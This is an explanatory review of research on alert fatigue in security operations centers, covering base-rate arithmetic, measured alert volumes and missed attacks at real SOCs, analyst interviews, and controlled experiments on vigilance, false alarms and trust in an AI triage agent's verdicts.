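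In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analyzed aircraft cockpits and power plant control rooms, where a person responds to automatic alarms. They found that the best threshold for the alarm alone is not the best for the alarm and the person together, and that designers should set it with the operator's workload in mind. Few designers of detection software seem to do so. *After the Breach* (2024), a review of research on incident response, examined 11 systems and found that only one accounted for the analyst's time.

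*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for detecting malicious commands that raised far more false positives than its developers expected. They traced this to the base rate, but still argued that having analysts sift through false positives was better than risking a missed attack. That is right as long as analysts are available and stay attentive. In the table above, this argument justifies moving from strict to medium, but not from medium to loose.

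### What counts as one event?

The most serious objection to Axelsson's calculation is that its result depends on the unit of counting. The figure of 1,020 alerts treats each log record separately, but Axelsson mostly counted in events of ten records, as in the analyst's example. Counted that way, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 gives his site 102 alerts a day, which take 8.5 hours to review. Precision is still 2%, because the base rate hasn't changed, but there is a tenth as much work. Axelsson admitted that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records, and suggested that different detectors and different intrusions might need different units.

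Grouping records into larger units can also raise precision. Suppose the million records come from 2,000 login sessions of 500 records each, and each of the two intrusions occupies one session. The base rate is then 1 in 1,000 sessions. A detector that caught both intrusions and flagged one in 1,000 harmless sessions would raise two real alarms and about two false ones.

But such a detector is much harder to build than one that flags one harmless *record* in 1,000. If the record detector's errors fell at random, about 39% of harmless sessions would contain at least one. The officer would have nearly 790 sessions to look through, two of them real, so switching to sessions without improving the detector would have saved less than a quarter of the work. A false alarm rate means little unless the unit is stated. (The same goes for AI agents, where a reviewer might count tool calls or whole runs.)

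Erbacher, of the US Army Research Laboratory, shows how many false alarms can result when a detector judges each packet separately. His example is a campus network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets an hour. He assumes false positives on 0.37% of packets, which he considers close to the best available from detectors that don't use signatures. A single detector would then raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst reviewed 12 alerts an hour, some 37,000 analysts would have to be on shift at any time, and around 148,000 on the payroll. Erbacher takes this as evidence that such detectors are far from usable. It seems to me at least as good a reason not to review packets one at a time, and he notes that sessions are less of a problem.

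Papers on detection also define the false alarm rate differently. Erbacher found that some divide false alarms by harmless events, as Axelsson did, and others by all alerts. If Axelsson's detector raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless events, its false alarm rate is 0.1% by the first definition and 98% by the second. Popular accounts also contain numerical errors. O'Reilly, the technical publisher, retells Axelsson's example with 20 intrusive records among 100,000 but keeps his base rate of 2 in 100,000, which is ten times too low for those numbers.

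### Grouping alerts and adding up traces

Axelsson's critics can also point out that false alarms aren't independent of one another. One misconfigured backup job may cause hundreds of them, and an analyst who understands one can quickly close the rest. If the 1,000 false alarms had 40 causes and software grouped them perfectly, the officer would need three and a half hours to review 42 groups, including the two intrusions.

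Grouping alerts makes the queue short enough to read, but most of it is still false, since only two of the 42 groups are real. Grouping is risky when an intrusion is mixed with harmless alerts, because one wrong verdict then closes them all. Erbacher recommends removing duplicates but complains that researchers rarely test how easily analysts can dismiss false positives. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the evidence for more ambitious grouping, which combines alerts to reconstruct an attack, comes overwhelmingly from public test datasets and simulations.

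Attacks also leave several traces, and the officer may need to notice only one. Suppose all ten records of an intrusion raise alerts, and the officer opens 96 of the day's 1,020 alerts at random. The chance of opening any particular alert is about 9%, but the chance of opening at least one of the ten is about 63%. This makes detection much more likely if a single record is enough to reveal the intruder.

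Software can also wait for traces of an attack to accumulate. Before any alert, the odds that an event belongs to an attack are about 1 to 50,000. If a detector catches every attack and flags 1 in 1,000 harmless events, its alert multiplies those odds by 1,000, raising them to 1 to 50. If a second detector with the same rates flags the same event, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, the odds rise to 20 to 1 and precision rises to 95%.

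Errors are often related. When an employee travels to Singapore and logs in, the unusual hour and country may trigger two alerts with the same innocent cause. Waiting before acting on an alert also gives a real intruder more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes this problem through "waiting-time policies". It argues that acting on every signal costs too much when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

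### If the base rate is wrong

Nobody knows the true base rate, and Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective. But even if intrusions were ten times as common as he assumed, a detector with perfect recall and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a precision of only 17%, up from 2%. For precision to reach two thirds, there would have to be 200 intrusions a day at a site with a couple of dozen users. If intrusions were rarer than he assumed, say one a month, only about one alert in 3,000 would be real.

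The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the conclusion that most alerts are false holds even if the base rate estimate is far off. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of alerts were traced to true attacks. That figure is a precision, so the base rate can't be calculated from it alone, but it is even lower than the 2% precision in Axelsson's example.

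### Why baselines suffer more

Bayes' rule applies to both signatures and baselines, since the formula contains only the base rate, recall and the false alarm rate. The two methods usually differ in their false alarm rates. A narrow signature fires on harmless activity only when that activity matches the pattern, which may never happen at a company where nobody runs the tool the signature detects. A baseline fires on any unusual activity, which is always present in a large company.

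A company that tracked 20 measures like Dana's file count for each of 1,000 employees would get about 54 false alerts a day, even if each measure produced only one every 370 days, as the bell curve predicts.

The test results that Axelsson reviewed fit this pattern. All the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times his target of 1 in 100,000, while the best signature-based detector in a trial for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to the target. The evidence was thin, since he found only one suitable study of anomaly detection, and the DARPA trial used simulated traffic, which US export restrictions kept him from examining. The signature-based detectors also did much worse on attacks that were new to them. Even so, *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still lists extra false positives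 as a drawback of anomaly detection.

A broad signature, such as one for any use of `ntdsutil`, may flag more harmless work than a well-fitted baseline. Axelsson also conceded that his base rate might be too low for an intruder who poses as an employee, since that intruder could leave traces in far more than ten records. Monitoring an account against its baseline for weeks therefore provides more evidence than his calculation assumes, unless the baseline already includes the intruder's activity.

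## Measurements and interviews in working security operations centers

Axelsson had to guess how many intrusions his hypothetical site would face. A few research teams have since studied working security operations centers (SOCs), where some counted alerts and others interviewed analysts. Such access is rare because the records reveal an organization's weaknesses. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies on AI for screening alerts, and only a small number drew on working SOCs.

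### Four years of alerts at a research center

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois runs thousands of servers for more than 17,000 users, and a nine-person SOC watches over them. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 115.6 million of the SOC's alerts, all from Zeek, a free program that monitors network traffic. The SOC also gets alerts from individual machines and commercial tools, but the researchers didn't have those alerts, so the real total was higher.

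The SOC received about 135,000 alerts a day from April 2018 to August 2020, and about 25,000 a day from December 2020 to July 2022, after it had tuned its rules and installed a system that automatically blocks addresses matching high-confidence patterns. The system handled 45% of the alerts in the second period, which left nearly 13,800 a day for nine people. Reviewing those at five minutes each would take about 1,150 hours a day, so the analysts can't have opened every one. Yang and colleagues counted the alerts the software raised but don't report how many anyone read.

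They sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the second period into four groups:

| Group | Meaning | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attacks | The attacker got in or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempts | The attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | The alert was correct, but the activity had a legitimate explanation | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | The researchers couldn't tell | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

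Yang and colleagues did most of this sorting with rules and confirmed some of the alerts by hand. They identified true attacks by matching the SOC's incident reports to alerts from the same day that involved the attacker's or victim's address. They counted an alert as an attempt if the blocker had acted on it and it had no known harmless cause. Two SOC analysts went through every category of alert with them and helped write rules that labeled alerts as benign triggers only when there was clear evidence. The unknown group contains the remaining alerts and could include attacks that the SOC missed.

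Other researchers tend to quote the 0.01% figure, but it reflects how many alerts one intruder set off as well as how rare attacks are. A single break-in in November 2021 produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts that came from attacks, and the other two attacks produced the remaining 13. Without that break-in, the share would have been less than one alert in a million. In either case, almost none of the alerts led analysts to an attack, as Axelsson's arithmetic predicts.

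About 2.7 million of the benign triggers came from outside firms that NCSA used to test its defenses, mostly as they searched for the Log4j flaw, a serious vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in late 2021. Another 1.4 million arose because NCSA hosts websites for partner organizations, which set off a rule meant to catch hijacked machines. A further 2.6 million were mainly notices that Zeek's own logging had failed. These notices have nothing to do with attacks and don't require an analyst to judge whether someone's behavior was legitimate. Leaving out these 2.6 million would lower the share of benign triggers from 49% to about 38%.

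Some of the unknown alerts, however, were probably benign triggers that nobody had documented. The researchers found 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts but weren't on the SOC's list of approved scanners. Some belonged to legitimate scanners that other departments ran without properly telling the SOC. The most persistent apparent attacker in the dataset, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocker and never documented.

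### Which attacks raised no alert

The SOC recorded 11 true attacks across both periods and discovered seven of them through Zeek alerts. The alerts for two of those seven are missing from the logs, so the researchers relied on the incident reports. The other four attacks raised no relevant alert. In two of them, the intruder took a small amount of data, such as credentials or meeting notes. In the third, the intruder sent a few phishing emails, and in the fourth, the intruder mined cryptocurrency on NCSA's computers. Account owners noticed two of these four attacks, and the other two were discovered through other people or tools.

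All four intrusions that Zeek missed began with a compromised user account. So did three of the seven it caught, but those intruders went on to scan other machines, send spam or open suspicious outgoing connections. NCSA's users log in from all over the world, so a login from abroad does little to distinguish an intruder from a legitimate user. CISA described the same difficulty with intruders who use valid passwords and ordinary tools.

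The noisy break-in of November 2021 shows that detection can depend heavily on what an intruder does after getting in. At 03:42 the intruder found a database server on which one account had no password, and within two minutes had downloaded three files to it. None of this raised an alert. The first alert came at 03:44, when the server started scanning outside machines, 250 of them in five seconds. The server generated 1,100 alerts over the next three and a half hours, whereas an average machine generates 0.14 in four hours. An analyst recognized the attack at 07:11 and cut the server off. Yang and colleagues point out that the intruder would have been hard to detect if the server had stayed quiet after the break-in.

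A large queue didn't always hide an attack, though. After missing the cryptocurrency miner, the SOC wrote a rule to detect that kind of activity. When someone later used an internal account to mine Bitcoin, the rule raised one alert on a day with nearly 25,000 others, and the SOC found the miner. In this case, having a specific rule seems to have mattered more than the length of the queue. The researchers also found that all three attacks in the second period produced rare combinations of alerts on a single machine, which suggests a way to rank the queue. But three attacks are too few to test it, and the researchers already knew which machines had been attacked when they looked.

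The SOC's older records, which cover 227 attacks since 2002, suggest that detection also depends on staffing. The SOC operates around the clock, with fewer people at night. More attacks started outside working hours than during them, but discoveries peaked between eight and ten in the morning and were most common on Mondays. Investigation took much longer than discovery. For the 28 attacks with usable dates, it lasted 53 days on average and 253 days at most.

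### What makes a rule noisy

In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025) studied which rules caused the noise at a commercial SOC that monitors other organizations' networks. They used 390 days of data from two customers, a large educational institution and an IT services company. In that time, the software raised about 30 million alerts and the SOC reported 42 incidents, counting only those in which at least one step of an attack had succeeded.

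The SOC had about 290,000 rules, of which some 9,000 served only as background information. Among the rest, just 791 fired at all during the study, and about 80% of those raised less than one alert a day. A very small number of rules caused most of the unnecessary work. (The noise at NCSA was uneven too: 2.3% of the targeted addresses accounted for 55% of the alerts in an expanded count.)

Teuwen and colleagues examined 54 of the noisiest rules for flaws. Many detected something associated with attacks rather than an attack itself. One rule, for example, fired whenever a program identified itself to a web server as "Go-http-client", the default name for software written in the Go programming language. Some malware uses that name, but so do harmless applications, and just one of these can raise an alert with every request it sends.

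Another common flaw was that a rule didn't check whether the attack had worked. One rule flagged any request for the administrator page of ColdFusion, a program for running websites. Most of its false alarms involved servers that didn't have ColdFusion, where the request could do no harm. The researchers' version raises an alert only if the server returns the page. Some rules also raised a new alert for each machine that the same scanner touched, when one alert a minute per scanner would have been enough for the analyst.

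Teuwen and colleagues compared 182 rules, grouped by the type of threat they detect, to see how much these choices mattered. Among 81 rules for attacks on public-facing software, those that matched a direct feature of the attack caused 78% less unnecessary work than those that matched a stand-in. Among the Log4j rules, those that limited repeat alerts caused 99% less unnecessary work than those that did not, but that group contained only nine rules. Rules written to catch more variants of an attack were noisier in three of the six groups, the same trade-off as with the Nmap rule's `dsize:0`.

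An experienced analyst at the SOC then rewrote some of the noisy rules. Over 27 days of live traffic, the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alerts than the old ones, a drop of 98%. That's a large reduction, even if some of those alerts were repeats that an analyst would have closed in a batch.

On a public dataset of simulated attacks, the new rules caught the same successful attacks as the old ones, in one case with three alerts instead of 320. By design, they no longer reported a failed attempt at guessing passwords or scans that found nothing open. This could lose early warnings. The NCSA intruder had scanned the network on five different days about a month before the break-in, and each scan raised an alert. Yang and colleagues see such early attempts as a chance to intervene, which rules that alert only on successful attacks would remove. However, nobody at NCSA acted on those five alerts,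 which were lost among millions of other attempts.

Teuwen and colleagues cite interviews by Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023), who found that SOCs commonly turn off noisy rules and that few have a routine way to report false positives to the people who write the rules. SOCs also often remove old rules. Yet ten of the 42 incidents in the study were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One of these rules, last revised in 2014 to detect the Zeus malware, caught a different infection that generated its web addresses in a similar way. Another four incidents were detected only by rules less than eight days old. A SOC that relies on signatures evidently needs to keep its old rules as well as add new ones.

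### What analysts mean by a false positive

Analysts often say that almost all their alerts are false. The title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) comes from an interview in which a lead analyst put the share at 99%. The researchers first surveyed 20 practitioners online, and 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, while two disagreed. They then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs, mostly in Britain. Five of the SOCs were outside firms that served paying customers. The researchers recruited through senior managers, so the sample wasn't random, and some interviewees may have been careful about what they said.

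Follow-up questions showed that the analysts used "false positive" to mean several different things. An incident responder distinguished alerts that were wrong from benign triggers, which are often caused by outdated versions of Java. In those cases the alert correctly reports a vulnerable version, but the company already knows about it and keeps it because an old system won't run without it. The responder said that most alerts were benign triggers. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% false positive figure consisted mostly of benign triggers, and so didn't show that the detection software worked badly.

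The line between a false positive and a benign trigger isn't always clear. One customer of an outside SOC sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Every sale set off an alert for an attack on the customer's database, because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data. By the definitions used here, these alerts were false positives, because the rule matched the words but there was no attack. An analyst might well call them benign triggers, since ordinary sales caused them. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off, because a real attack might use the same words.

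This ambiguity may explain a disagreement in the research. The 18 SOC members Kokulu and colleagues interviewed for a 2019 study didn't regard false positives as a serious problem. But most of the 20 people in Alahmadi's survey said false positives were frequent, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Two people can give opposite answers about the same queue if only one of them counts the Java alerts as false positives.

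### How analysts check an alert

The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed described similar procedures for reviewing alerts. They ask, for instance, whether the activity is still going on and which programs were running on the server at the time. The answers may be in the logs, but interpreting them requires knowing how the particular organization's network is laid out, what its staff normally do, and what has changed recently.

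Analysts often lack that knowledge. One described a flood of pings that nobody could explain, not even the networking team, which sat next to the SOC. Someone had deployed a new security tool without telling anyone. NCSA's undocumented scanners posed a similar problem. The point on which logs and interviews agree most closely is probably that many alerts are hard to judge because the organization hasn't recorded what its own people are doing.

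Outside firms have a harder time judging alerts than in-house teams. They see only the logs that the customer agrees to share, and some government customers classify their network diagrams, so analysts without the right clearance can't see them. An in-house analyst can ask the manager sitting a few feet away. Outside firms also worry about appearing incompetent, and one engineer said that their analysts tended to pass on a lot of alerts to be safe, which leaves the customer to judge them. A busy SOC may therefore escalate many alerts because of its contract, whatever its analysts think of them.

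### Right verdicts and wrong reasons

The interviews record how analysts say they check alerts. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well analysts could explain particular decisions. Twelve full-time analysts at a European SOC each received six cases based on real alerts from their own workplace. The cases together contained over 30,000 logged events. For each case, the analysts had to say whether the alert pointed to a real security problem and explain why in their own words.

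The analysts' verdicts were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain a case well. Some analysts complained of missing information, although they had all the tools they needed to find it.

The 83% is less impressive than it sounds because at least four of the six cases had harmless causes: a scheduled security scan, a developer's ordinary traffic, a Microsoft connection test and an unstable Wi-Fi link. Someone who answered "false alarm" every time would have been right in at least two thirds of the cases without checking any logs. The sample was also small, with twelve people from one SOC, and Moosmann and colleagues don't claim that their results apply elsewhere.

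A wrong explanation can matter even when the verdict is right, because the explanation often determines what happens next. Suppose an analyst correctly dismisses the alerts from the scheduled scan but blames a faulty printer. The SOC might then write an exception for the printer, which would leave the scanner's alerts in the queue and give an intruder a machine to hide on. The case would also mislead the next analyst who looks it up.

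The result is also a reason to be cautious about interviews in general. If analysts often can't give the correct cause of an alert they have just judged, they may not accurately describe how they usually judge alerts either. Alahmadi's survey supports this caution, since 11 of the 20 respondents said they sometimes relied on experience and intuition to detect attacks, and people may describe their intuition poorly even when they use it well.

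### Burnout

Sathya Chandran Sundaramurthy and colleagues used a method from anthropology, placing researchers in jobs inside SOCs to observe analysts over months. Their 2015 model describes burnout as a cycle in which managers give little authority to analysts who lack skills, and analysts without authority can only follow procedures. Because these analysts have no chance to try anything new, they learn little and stay unskilled until they lose interest or leave.

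Too many false alerts could wear analysts down even in a well-run SOC. Alahmadi and colleagues treat this as separate from the problems in the earlier model, which they describe as mainly about management, including how SOCs assess their staff. Some SOCs count the tickets each analyst closes. This gives analysts a reason to close doubtful alerts quickly, since half an hour of investigation that finds nothing looks wasted. Each problem can make the other worse, but reducing the number of alerts wouldn't fix a bad way of assessing people.

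Fieldwork can also reveal quarrels that alert logs don't record. Teuwen and colleagues mention one from Sundaramurthy's research, in which an analyst blamed an engineer for the work caused by a noisy rule the engineer had written. Such resentment is understandable, since so few SOCs pass complaints back to the people who write the rules. The fieldwork offers explanations of why analysts burn out, but it doesn't measure how many more attacks burned-out analysts miss.

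### Why published alert counts differ

Companies that sell security software publish many of the best-known figures on alert volume. Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity* cites the company's own research for an average of 2,992 alerts a day per organization in 2026, 63% of which go unaddressed. Vectra presents these figures without saying who answered or what counted as an alert, and it sells a product that it advertises as reducing alert noise by up to 99%.

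The same article cites a figure from Microsoft and the research firm Omdia that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated. The 63% and 42% figures could differ because the surveys covered different organizations, or because "unaddressed" and "uninvestigated" mean different things. If software automatically blocks the threat behind an alert, the alert has arguably been addressed, though nobody investigated it. Vectra's average fell by a third between 2023 and 2026, yet 77% of organizations in another survey quoted by Vectra AI said their alert volume had risen.

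The counts from working SOCs vary even more:

| Where | Alerts a day | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| NCSA, 2018–2020 | 135,000 | Network alerts before automatic blocking |
| NCSA, 2020–2022 | 25,000 | Network alerts, including those the blocker handled |
| NCSA, 2020–2022 | 13,800 | The same, without those the blocker handled |
| NCSA, 2020–2022 | 86,000 | All of them, with summaries of scans split up by target |
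| The SOC that Teuwen and colleagues studied | 77,000 | Two customers, including rules that the SOC had suppressed |
| Vectra AI's survey | 2,992 | An average across organizations |

Three of these rows describe the same network in the same 20 months. Zeek normally writes one alert when an attacker scans 200 machines. Yang and colleagues split each of these summary alerts into one alert per target to find out which machines the attackers had targeted, which turned 14.4 million alerts into 49.5 million for the same activity. Some people also count the "alarms" that a SIEM raises after combining several alerts from individual tools, which the analysts in Alahmadi's study distinguished from the alerts themselves.

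Alert volume also varies with the size of the organization. In Alahmadi's survey, 45% of practitioners said they received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while those who received more than 100,000 all worked for large enterprises. An average over such different organizations describes few of them. Alert counts are useful for following one SOC over time if it keeps the same rules for grouping and blocking, but they are a poor basis for comparing two SOCs. Without the number of alerts people opened, they are also almost useless for measuring workload.

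### Attacks that nobody found

Logs and interviews both suggest that most alerts don't uncover an attack, and that many correctly report legitimate activity. The evidence on missed attacks is less consistent. The commercial SOC that Teuwen and colleagues studied said that, judging by its dealings with customers, it had not missed any incident within its scope. At NCSA, four of 11 known attacks raised no relevant network alert. The commercial SOC may have been better at detecting attacks, or its customers may not have noticed the ones it missed, such as an intruder copying a few documents and leaving.

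Even the NCSA figure covers only attacks that somebody discovered. The SOC found seven of those 11 (64%) through network alerts, but counting any undiscovered attacks would lower the percentage. The SOC's detection times have the same limitation. Since 2011 it has found nearly every attack on its list on the day the attack began, whereas some earlier ones took more than 300 days. Better monitoring and more staff probably account for much of the improvement. But attacks that are hard to discover are less likely to be on the list, and an intruder who got in during 2021 and stayed hidden wouldn't be on it at all. Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage suggests that such intruders exist.

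Analysts can't say from memory how many attacks their tools miss. When Alahmadi and colleagues asked whether monitoring tools frequently failed to detect attacks, five people agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral. They were far more divided on this than on false positives. An analyst sees false alarms every day, but learns of a missed attack only if someone else finds it. At NCSA, some missed attacks could be among the 3.4 million alerts that the researchers couldn't explain, and others may have raised no alert.

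## Controlled experiments on how people respond to alarms

Researchers who plant the attacks in an experiment know how many of them people miss, which a working SOC can't know. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the share of false alarms. This is useful because "alert fatigue" covers several reactions with different causes:

| Reaction | What brings it on | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
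| Vigilance decrement | A long time spent watching | Misses more signals, or reacts more slowly, as time passes |
| Low-prevalence effect | Real attacks are rare | Misses a larger share of them |
| Distrust | The alarm has often been wrong | Ignores it, or takes longer to check it |
| Habituation | The same message keeps appearing | Stops paying attention, even if the message is true |
| Automation bias | The system is usually right | Accepts its wrong advice, or does nothing when it raises no alarm |

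An analyst who wrongly closes a real alert late in a shift could be showing any of these effects, and the closed ticket would look the same in each case.

### Attention during a long watch

In the Second World War, British radar operators began to miss U-boats after about half an hour at their screens. The Royal Air Force asked a researcher named Mackworth to find out why. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes his test, in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Observers pressed a button when they saw a double jump. Correct detections fell by 10% in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour session.

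Guidetti and colleagues found only three versions of this test for network defense. In one, 20 military and civilian defenders watched for suspicious internet addresses they had memorized, and their performance declined over 40-minute sessions. In another, Sawyer and colleagues varied how quickly new events appeared and how often one was a signal. By the end, people were detecting about 78% of signals in three of the four conditions, but only 44% when events were fast and signals were rare. The average decline was about 15%, but there was almost none when events were fast and signals were common.

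In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (2023), Guidetti's team had network defense analysts spend an hour rating alerts on one screen while watching for warning signs on two others. Performance improved over the hour, perhaps through practice, when the task was at its hardest throughout, but declined when the task started easy and became harder. The decline doesn't show that the analysts were getting tired, because the last minutes had twice as many events per minute as the first and the signals were harder to see.

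These experiments apply best to someone watching a live display for something to happen. An analyst working through a queue has to decide on every alert, which may hold attention better, but the analyst also works for far longer than an hour.

### Rare attacks in an inbox

People also miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are rare. In *Hacking The Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock gave participants a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. On such a curve, halving the attack rate from 2% to 1% lowers accuracy as much as halving it from 20% to 10%.

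This decline in skill adds to the problem Axelsson described, where precision is low even if the analyst's skill never changes. The measurement at the lowest attack rate is coarse, though, because 1% of 300 emails is only three attacks per person.

Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox": the more attacks software removes, the more likely people are to miss the rest. The total number missed can still fall. For example, if people miss 10% of attacks when there are 60 in the inbox, and 50% when a filter has left only three, the number missed falls from six to one or two. The danger is assuming that people will catch the filter's mistakes as reliably as they caught attacks before it was added.

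An attacker could also exploit the effect. Guidetti's review describes "prevalence denial" attacks, in which the attacker floods analysts with harmless signals before beginning the intrusion.

### Distrust and habituation

Other experiments test how people respond when they know an alarm is unreliable. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarizes several in which operators learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. In each case, the operators responded to roughly that percentage of alarms.

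Responding to alarms in proportion to how often they are real is a poor strategy if the alarms all look alike. If 25 of 100 alarms are real, an operator who responds to a random quarter of them catches about six real ones and misses about 19. Responding to every alarm would catch all 25. Ignoring every alarm would be the right decision 75 times, compared with about 62 times for responding to a random quarter.

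Operators who can check an alarm do so more often when they know it is unreliable, and this slows them down. When they can't check, they tend to respond to every alarm or to none. In a security operations center, where analysts can usually consult other logs, distrust might therefore slow them down before it makes them miss attacks.

People can habituate to alarms even when none of them are false. *When information security depends on font size* defines habituation as a "decreased response to repeated stimulation" and explains that it can carry over to a new warning that looks like a familiar one. According to *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a research review, the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to two within three exposures. Some of that drop is harmless, since people don't need 15 seconds to reread a message they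 know. The drop becomes dangerous when a different message appears in the same box and people spend only two seconds on that too.

Brain imaging supports the idea that this happens quickly. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, used functional MRI to study repetition suppression, the weakening of the brain's response to a repeated image. Imaging research cited in the review of security warnings found that visual processing dropped by a large amount at the second exposure, too early for tiredness to be a likely cause. These studies concern warnings to ordinary computer users, who don't investigate alerts for a living. SOC tickets also have a familiar layout, but the accounts and addresses in them change, as do the details in approval prompts for AI agents.

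### Layman and Roden's fifty alarms

Layman and Roden tested whether more false alarms make people worse at judging intrusion alerts. In 2019, they recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through computing courses, mailing lists and the university's IT security office. Each volunteer played a junior analyst deciding whether to escalate or dismiss alerts.

All the alerts were for impossible travel. A typical one showed successful logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. It also listed the number of failed logins, the type of internet provider, and the likelihood that the user had a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a login appear to come from elsewhere. A "security playbook" listed travel times and explained how to judge the alerts. The alerts came from a dataset that Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, derived from real alarms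 at the university.

Each participant judged 50 alerts, plus two that checked whether they were paying attention. For one group, 50% of the alerts were false, and for the other, 86%. Participants did not know the rate for their group or learn whether their answers were right. Excluding one person who failed an attention check left 25 people in the 50% group and 26 in the 86% group.

| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
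|---|---|---|
| Real and false alarms | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Recall: share of real alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Recall, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision: share of escalated alarms that were real, median | 80% | 33% |
| Precision, mean | 80% | 42% |
| Correct decisions, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in precision is statistically significant, but the base rate explains most of it. Suppose a person always escalates 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones. With 25 of each, she escalates 20 real alarms and five false ones, so her precision is 80%. With seven real alarms and 43 false ones, she escalates about six real and nine false, so her precision drops to 39% even though her judgment is the same. That is close to the second group's mean of 42%. The two groups also made correct decisions equally often.

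Layman and Roden's study suggests that a 50% false alarm rate would reduce the number of false alarms analysts pass on to senior colleagues. This would be worthwhile, since somebody has to investigate each one. Layman and Roden go further and conclude that analysts would become substantially more accurate, which is a less safe conclusion.

The result for recall is less certain. The medians were close, but the mean was nine percentage points lower in the group with more false alarms. That difference wasn't statistically significant. Each person saw only seven real alarms, so missing one lowered their recall by 14 points. The experiment doesn't show that false alarms make people miss attacks, but it was too small to rule this out. Layman and Roden suggest the effect may appear only when real attacks are much rarer, as in the 1% condition of the email study.

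The group with more false alarms was about 40% slower, which is consistent with the experiments on distrust. But this may be because false alarms take longer to judge than real ones. Layman and Roden acknowledge that someone still needs to compare the times for each kind. The two groups reported similar frustration, effort and confidence, so there was little sign of fatigue in the everyday sense.

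An earlier experiment by Dutt and colleagues, which Layman and Roden cite, avoids the base-rate problem. One group trained on a set of alarms in which 52% were real threats, and another on a set in which 12% were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had seen more threats in training caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. This is some evidence against a suggestion in Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019), *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, that analysts grow comfortable with high false alarm rates because they learn from the false alarms what normal activity looks like.

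### Triage with a machine's advice

Software increasingly gives analysts a verdict along with the alert. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested one such product, a Microsoft agent that assesses emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono, who works for Microsoft, randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups. The first group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. The second saw the emails in the same order but didn't know about the agent, and the control group saw them in random order without verdicts.

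The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the study, so Bono created some. To plant a miss, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a plausible explanation. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained one planted miss and one planted false alarm.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and agreed | Control analysts who reached the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
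| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

A verdict of "malicious" made no significant difference, whether right or wrong. A verdict of "not malicious" made analysts better at clearing harmless emails but much more likely to miss a planted attack. Per queue, they raised about four fewer false alarms and missed about 0.3 more attacks, or one extra missed attack for every 14 false alarms avoided.

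Some of this trust was reasonable. Bono had told the analysts that "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, and they earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. If a miss is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, an analyst should treat an email as malicious when the chance that it is exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). With *r* = 4 the threshold is 20%, well above the 5% chance that a "not malicious" verdict was wrong. An analyst with no other evidence should have accepted that verdict unless a miss was more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. But the analysts could also inspect the emails, and the control group caught 83% of the same attacks.

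The order of the queue may also have contributed. Analysts who had the agent's verdicts saw the planted miss among a run of harmless emails, where the low-prevalence effect could have made them less vigilant. The group with the same order but no verdicts could help separate these causes, but Bono's published figures for planted misses cover only the other two groups.

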